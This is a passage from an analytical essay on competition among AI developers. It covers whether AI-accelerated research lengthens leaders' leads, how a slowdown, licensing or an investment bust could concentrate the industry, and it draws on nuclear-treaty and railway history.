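A simple example shows that the feedback alone would not lengthen the lag. Suppose every developer improves by one point a month until its model reaches 100 points, and by two points a month after that because the model speeds up research. The leader is four months ahead, so when it reaches 100, the follower is at 96. Four months later, the follower reaches 100 and the leader is at 108. The gap has doubled from four points to eight, but the follower now also improves by two points a month, so it is still four months behind.

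The lag would grow only if the follower gained less from a model of the same quality than the leader did. That could easily happen, because the follower has fewer chips to run AI researchers and their experiments, and the leader may keep its best methods secret. But a follower can often rent a model better than its own and so begin to speed up earlier.

Compute also limits the feedback. In Tadepalli's formula for progress in methods, ten times as much research labour with the same compute speeds up progress by a factor of only 10^0.55, or about 3.5. On those assumptions the leader would still need more chips for experiments, which even a well-funded developer can buy only slowly. This makes a sudden, permanent lead less likely, but it also favours the developers that already have the most chips.

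A wider capability gap could matter even if the time lag stayed the same. Four months is a short time for a business choosing a supplier, but if progress became much faster, a model four months newer might find software flaws that older models could not. The warhead figures show the reverse, because the Soviet Union became much more dangerous to the United States even as its lag grew.

### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

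Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that when the leading developers were debating a slowdown in September 2026, critics objected that it could strengthen those developers just as many others were trying to catch up. This seems odd at first, because followers normally gain when the leader stops.

The effect depends on which developers the rule binds. If only the largest companies had to pause for three months, a follower six months behind could cut its lag to three months. If every developer had to pause for three months whenever its models reached a given level, the follower would later have to pause too, and its lag would return to six months. Under a permanent limit, leaders would stop just below it and followers would catch up. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed something similar, but a company could cross his limits once it understood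 and monitored its models well enough. Large companies with many safety researchers would probably meet that condition first.

Companies with equal models would still have unequal positions in the market. While model quality stayed the same, buyers would choose by price, reliability and habit. Low prices favour followers such as DeepSeek, but the leaders would keep their existing customers and contracts, and could use the time to repay debts or build data centres. Investors might also hesitate to finance a newcomer that was not allowed to overtake anyone.

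Licensing raises a separate problem because small companies would pay as much to comply as large ones. If a licence cost $10 million a year, a start-up with an annual budget of $100 million would spend a tenth of it on compliance. The same licence would equal about 0.1% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute alone in the third quarter. David Sacks objects to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for this reason. Even under a revenue test like California's, a start-up would face the full cost once its revenue passed the limit.

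Nuclear law offers a precedent for the critics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, which limits the recognised group to the five members of the early club. The treaty asks all other states to forgo nuclear weapons but gives the five only a general duty to negotiate about disarmament. India called this discriminatory and refused to sign. The treaty fixed the group's membership but not the size of its arsenals. The Soviet Union's grew from about 9,400 warheads in 1968 to 45,000 in 1986, according to the CNDP table.

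An AI licence would be less rigid than the treaty if any company could get one by meeting a published standard. It would be closer to the treaty if the standard depended on past performance, or if the government consulted mainly the companies that already had licences. Market concentration also strengthens the case for some regulation. Vipra and Korinek recommended quality standards for the most capable models because customers of a near-monopoly cannot easily switch suppliers.

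A voluntary slowdown may pose a greater risk to competition than one imposed by a public rule. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and leading developers that privately agreed to hold back their next models could be breaking it. Those excluded by a public rule could at least challenge it.

### What a financial bust would do

A collapse in AI investment would probably put some developers out of business, and the survivors might buy their assets. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the American railway busts could let dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

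The railway history supports the warning. American companies built far more track than they could pay for, and after the financial panic of 1893, operators of about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt. Bankers such as J. P. Morgan reorganised them into larger systems. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the track.

In AI, a bust would hurt the independent developers most. Google and Meta could pay for their research out of advertising profits, while Anthropic relies on future income to meet its commitments. If Google took over Anthropic and kept its compute, for example, the effective number for the five American developers would fall from 4.5 to 3.1.

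A bust could instead reduce concentration by making chips cheap. Telecommunications companies laid too much optical fibre before the crash of 2000, and later internet companies benefited from the low prices. Cheap chips from bankrupt owners could likewise let a newcomer run experiments it could not afford before. But AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, whereas fibre lasts for decades, so a newcomer would have to raise money while investors were still frightened and use the chips before they became obsolete.

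Merger law could also become less of an obstacle in a bust. American authorities may allow a company to buy a failing rival that would otherwise close, if no other suitable buyer has made a reasonable offer. Several developers could meet that test at once, and the hyperscalers would be among the few bidders with cash.
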